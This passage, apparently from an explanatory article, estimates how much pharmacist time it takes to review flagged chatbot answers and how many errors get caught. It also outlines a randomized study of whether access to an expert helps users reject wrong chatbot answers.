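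It also has to limit how much of the expert's time it takes. If a pharmacist needed three minutes for each question, reviewing all 1,000 answers in the earlier example would take 50 hours. Reviewing only the flagged ones would take about four hours if there were few shared mistakes, and the pharmacist would find 31 or 32 of the 50 errors. If there were many shared mistakes, the review would take about three hours and the pharmacist would find only 13 or 14. The users who got the other wrong answers would go ahead without asking anyone.

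Researchers could test whether access to an expert helps by giving people written cases with right and wrong chatbot answers and letting a randomly chosen half send questions to a pharmacist or a housing adviser. They should count how often people accept wrong answers and reject right ones. They should also count the questions people could have sent but didn't, because an expert can't correct an answer that nobody asks about.
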